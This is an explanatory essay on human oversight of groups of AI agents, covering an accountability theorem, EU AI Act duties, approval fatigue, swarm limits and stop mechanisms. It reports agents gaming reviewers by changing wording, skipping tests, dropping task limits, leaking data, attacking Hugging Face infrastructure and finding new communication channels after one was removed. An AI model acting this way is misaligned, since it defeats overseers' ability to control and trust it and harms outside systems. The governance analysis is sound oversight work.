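They score an agent's autonomy in four respects: its beliefs, its actions, its aims and its contacts with other agents. The theorem uses only the action and belief scores, which run from 0 to 1. The action score is the share of the agent's actions that its supervisor would not approve. The belief score is the share of the agent's beliefs, measured as information, that nobody could infer from the supervisor's beliefs. The product of the two scores is the agent's compound autonomy, so an agent with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 has a compound autonomy of 0.72.

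The theorem applies to loops in which people and agents influence one another. For example, one agent drafts a plan, another revises it, a person comments, and the first agent adapts to the comments. Let *n* be the number of participants in the smallest such loop, and *a* the lowest compound autonomy of any agent in a loop of this kind. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no participant can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − *a*. The participants' shares can then add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than 100% if:

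a > 1 − 1/n

In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each participant can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, which leaves 10% that nobody bears. Tibebu and Shemtaga call the threshold the accountability horizon, and conclude that above it, auditing can help only if it also makes the agents less autonomous. The theorem doesn't apply if the work flows only from agents to people, with nothing fed back.

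The step about foresight doesn't hold in general, because someone can foresee an outcome without predicting what any agent will do. If a group has leaked data in nine of its last ten runs, the head of engineering can be fairly sure it will do so again, however independent the agents are. The proof limits how much a participant can learn about an outcome from what they know of the others, but it doesn't account for how likely the outcome was to begin with.

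Other assumptions fit real groups poorly too. The theorem concerns outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, but an overseer who chose the goals, members and permissions has affected almost everything the group does. The model also assumes that connections stay fixed, which excludes agents that find new ways to communicate, and that feedback dies down, which excludes habits that keep spreading. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 artificial groups, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether their calculations are consistent, not whether the model describes real groups.

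The law doesn't always limit responsibility to what a person could foresee, either. An employer can be fully liable for an employee's negligence, and courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm. A company can similarly decide in advance who answers for a group of agents, and give that person the authority and time to do the job. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest preventing agents from adapting to reviewers' responses during a review, a precaution that doesn't depend on the theorem. An agent that can see which wording gets its work approved may learn to change the wording without changing the work.

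### What rules and guidelines ask of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

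The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. A company in such a field should check the date for its kind of system before treating Article 14 as binding. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technical standard on human oversight was still a working draft in early 2026, and that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

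Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the software agents. In a list of common uses, Nannini and colleagues class agents that screen job applicants as high-risk but not agents that write and release code. Coding agents fall under the Act's transparency rules, and under separate cybersecurity law if their code goes into products. The head of engineering would need a stop button for practical reasons even if the Act didn't require one.

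Nannini and colleagues reach a stricter conclusion about high-risk systems. If an agent's behaviour drifts and nobody can trace how, the system can't currently meet the Act's requirements. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of what an agent does to the outside world, which systems and data it uses, and whom it affects. That inventory would help any overseer see which actions might need approval.

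The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has no legal force and describes itself as "not a policy document". Its companion report on agents accepts that people can't approve each step of long and complex tasks, and recommends human decisions at defined points. The report also describes Singapore's own framework for agents, which lists four occasions for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user.

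Bengio and colleagues also report that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity identify a weakness called approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests start to accept them without reading them. Anthropic found that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted them more often. These users seem to have moved from approving to monitoring, although the finding doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

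Bengio and colleagues would relax the approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This makes sense for a single agent with a long record but is riskier for a group, because a group's routine work is weak evidence of how it will behave in a new situation. The companion report doesn't cover agents that pursue the wrong goal while working as designed, and it calls the governance of groups a pressing challenge.

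### Better surroundings, smaller groups or human commitments

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Noema, November 2026), Bariach and Law favour investing in the conditions that agents share. A shared condition can protect against every agent at once. A grader that checked the meaning of a proof would have blocked false proofs from all 100 mathematics agents, and in tests, OpenAI's customer settings made its agents far less likely to attack infrastructure. But a flaw in a shared condition also affects every agent, as happened with the original grader. Investing in shared conditions therefore has to include inspecting and repairing them.

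Tom Davenport takes a harder line in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (September 2026) and would ban large swarms. Unlike most of the measures discussed here, a limit on size works even if nobody notices a problem. If a bad habit can't spread beyond a group of ten agents, it can't reach 64. But deciding what counts as a group is difficult. A ban on deliberately running large teams would not have covered OpenAI's July group, whose members met through a shared software store. A limit on how many agents can write to the same place would address the real risk more directly.

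A ban would also rule out useful work, such as the large shared search for security holes described earlier. Splitting the software agents into ten separate groups of ten might keep most of the benefit, with a person or a simple program passing finished work between the groups. This would slow the work, and the head of engineering would have to look for hidden connections between the groups, such as shared log files.

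*From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026) argues for leaving commitments with the user. Agents could prepare a promised delivery date, a supplier contract or a public release, for example, but a person would make the commitment. This fits the earlier finding that agents dividing up a task tend to pass on the work and drop the limits, because the person making the final commitment can still apply a limit that the agents lost. However, the person sees only what the agents have prepared. If the agents have already built everything around one supplier, refusing the contract may be so expensive that the person has little choice. The person should therefore see the choice of supplier before the agents start building.

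These proposals deal with different weaknesses, and an overseer can combine them. Better conditions reduce how often things go wrong, smaller groups limit how far a fault spreads, and human commitments protect decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Where approval is still worth the time

Approval is most valuable for actions that cannot be undone, because later sampling or alarms cannot repair the damage. It is also worth keeping for changes of goal, because an agent's later work may match the new goal perfectly, and a reviewer who samples that work can then find nothing wrong. Only a comparison with the original request can reveal the change, as in the typesetting project.

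For the software agents, a mixed arrangement could look like this:

| Situation | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible work within the limits | The agents, with random samples for a reviewer | Fixing a bug |
| Irreversible action | A person, beforehand | Deleting customer records or sending data outside the company |
| Change to goals, permissions or membership | A person, beforehand | Lowering the standard for finished work |
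| Sign of rapid spread | Software pauses the agents, and a person decides when to restart | Several agents start skipping tests within minutes |

The agents shouldn't decide which row an action belongs in, since an agent under time pressure may classify a deletion as routine cleanup. Software can sort most actions by the permission they use. For example, it can hold every request to delete a customer's record, whatever reason the agent gives.

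Some irreversible actions can also be made reversible. If the system keeps deleted records for 30 days, agents can delete records without asking, and only permanent removal needs approval. A ten-minute delay on outgoing email gives someone a chance to cancel a message. Bengio and colleagues cite a proposal from Google Cloud to bundle an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them together. Each change leaves fewer requests to approve, which helps reduce approval fatigue.

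A request for approval has to include both the action the agent wants to take and the situation that would result. In the earlier log-file example, a reviewer who saw only "give the analytics service access to the log folder" might agree, but would probably refuse if the request also included the fact that the folder held customers' addresses and that another agent had extended the storage period to a year.

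Pauses can be automatic because a mistaken pause wastes little time. If three false alarms a day each stop the group for ten minutes, the agents lose about 2% of their working time, which is acceptable if a spreading fault could do serious harm. But if alarms become frequent, people will dismiss them as readily as they dismiss requests for approval, so someone should track how many turn out to be real.

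### Being able to stop the group

Bengio and colleagues say that people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent must not be able to interfere. The stop mechanism should therefore run on a system the agents can't reach, rather than depend on the agents following an instruction to shut down when asked.

An overseer can intervene without shutting everything down. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework that first slows an agent's use of its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and permanently shuts it down only in critical cases. These steps give the overseer more of the varied responses that Ashby's law calls for, and make it easier to act early. A manager who would hesitate to stop all 100 agents on a suspicion might readily restrict their releases for half an hour.

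OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At the software agents' pace, the whole group would take about 58 more actions in that time. If the number of agents with a habit doubled every four minutes, it would grow by only about 11% before the halt.

At that speed, most of the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding to act. OpenAI took about a week to notice the July attack on Hugging Face, and in June its staff knew about the message board but saw no need to stop the test. A faster switch would have changed little in either case. Someone on duty needs the authority to use the switch without calling a meeting, and a rule for when to use it, such as after any unexplained contact with another company's systems.

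Stopping the agents' output also leaves some of their effects in place. Programs they started may keep running, passwords they copied still work, and a half-changed database may be worse than either the old version or the new one. The head of engineering should therefore rehearse a stop in a copy of the system and see what is still running afterwards.

Before restarting the agents, the overseer has to change whatever caused the problem. If they restart with the same goals, notes and permissions, they are likely to repeat what they did before. OpenAI's agents were communicating through the new software store within days of losing the old one.
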